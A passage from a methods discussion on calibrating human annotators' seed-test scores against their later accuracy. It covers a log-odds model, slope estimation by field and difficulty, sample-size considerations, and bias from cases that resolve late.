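2. They label the unsettled cases in the same format, mixed in with ordinary work. The organisers store the labels and don't use the seed scores to decide who labels what.
3. When the answers arrive, someone who hasn't seen the labels writes the key.
4. The organisers compare each person's seed score with their later accuracy, allowing for the difficulty of each case.

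A simple model for the last step is

log-odds that annotator a is right on case i = c + β(sₐ − s̄) − dᵢ

Here c is the pool's average on the later cases and dᵢ is how much harder case i is than a typical one. The estimate of c replaces the first s̄ in the weighting formula.

The organisers should estimate the slope separately by field and by difficulty. If the slope were 0.9 on routine drug questions and 0.2 on questions about new drugs, the average could look acceptable but be misleading for new drugs, the cases the developer most wanted labelled. The organisers can then hold back some of the later cases and check whether discounted weights perform better than equal weights on them.

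Luck in the seed scores makes the measured slope smaller. If the organisers keep using a test of the same length, the slope already includes the right correction for luck, so shrinking the scores as well would correct for it twice.

A single panel of four is far too small for this test. Suppose 50 annotators each label the same 100 cases, with an average accuracy of 75%. Their seed scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, and differences in accuracy unrelated to those scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from 0 or 1, but not from 0.62, where the lithium label changes.

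Institutions can record both test scores and performance on real cases, as they do in breast screening. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* describes clinical audits as the main source of feedback for screening services, and PERFORMS supplies the test scores. Few annotation projects have similar records, because developers usually train on the labels and move on before the correct answers are known.

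Even a careful test would cover only cases that eventually resolve. Cases that resolve within a year are probably more like the seed questions than cases that take ten years or never resolve. Organisers can check for this by comparing cases that resolved early with cases that resolved late. If the slope falls as the wait gets longer, they should assume a lower slope for cases that are still open.
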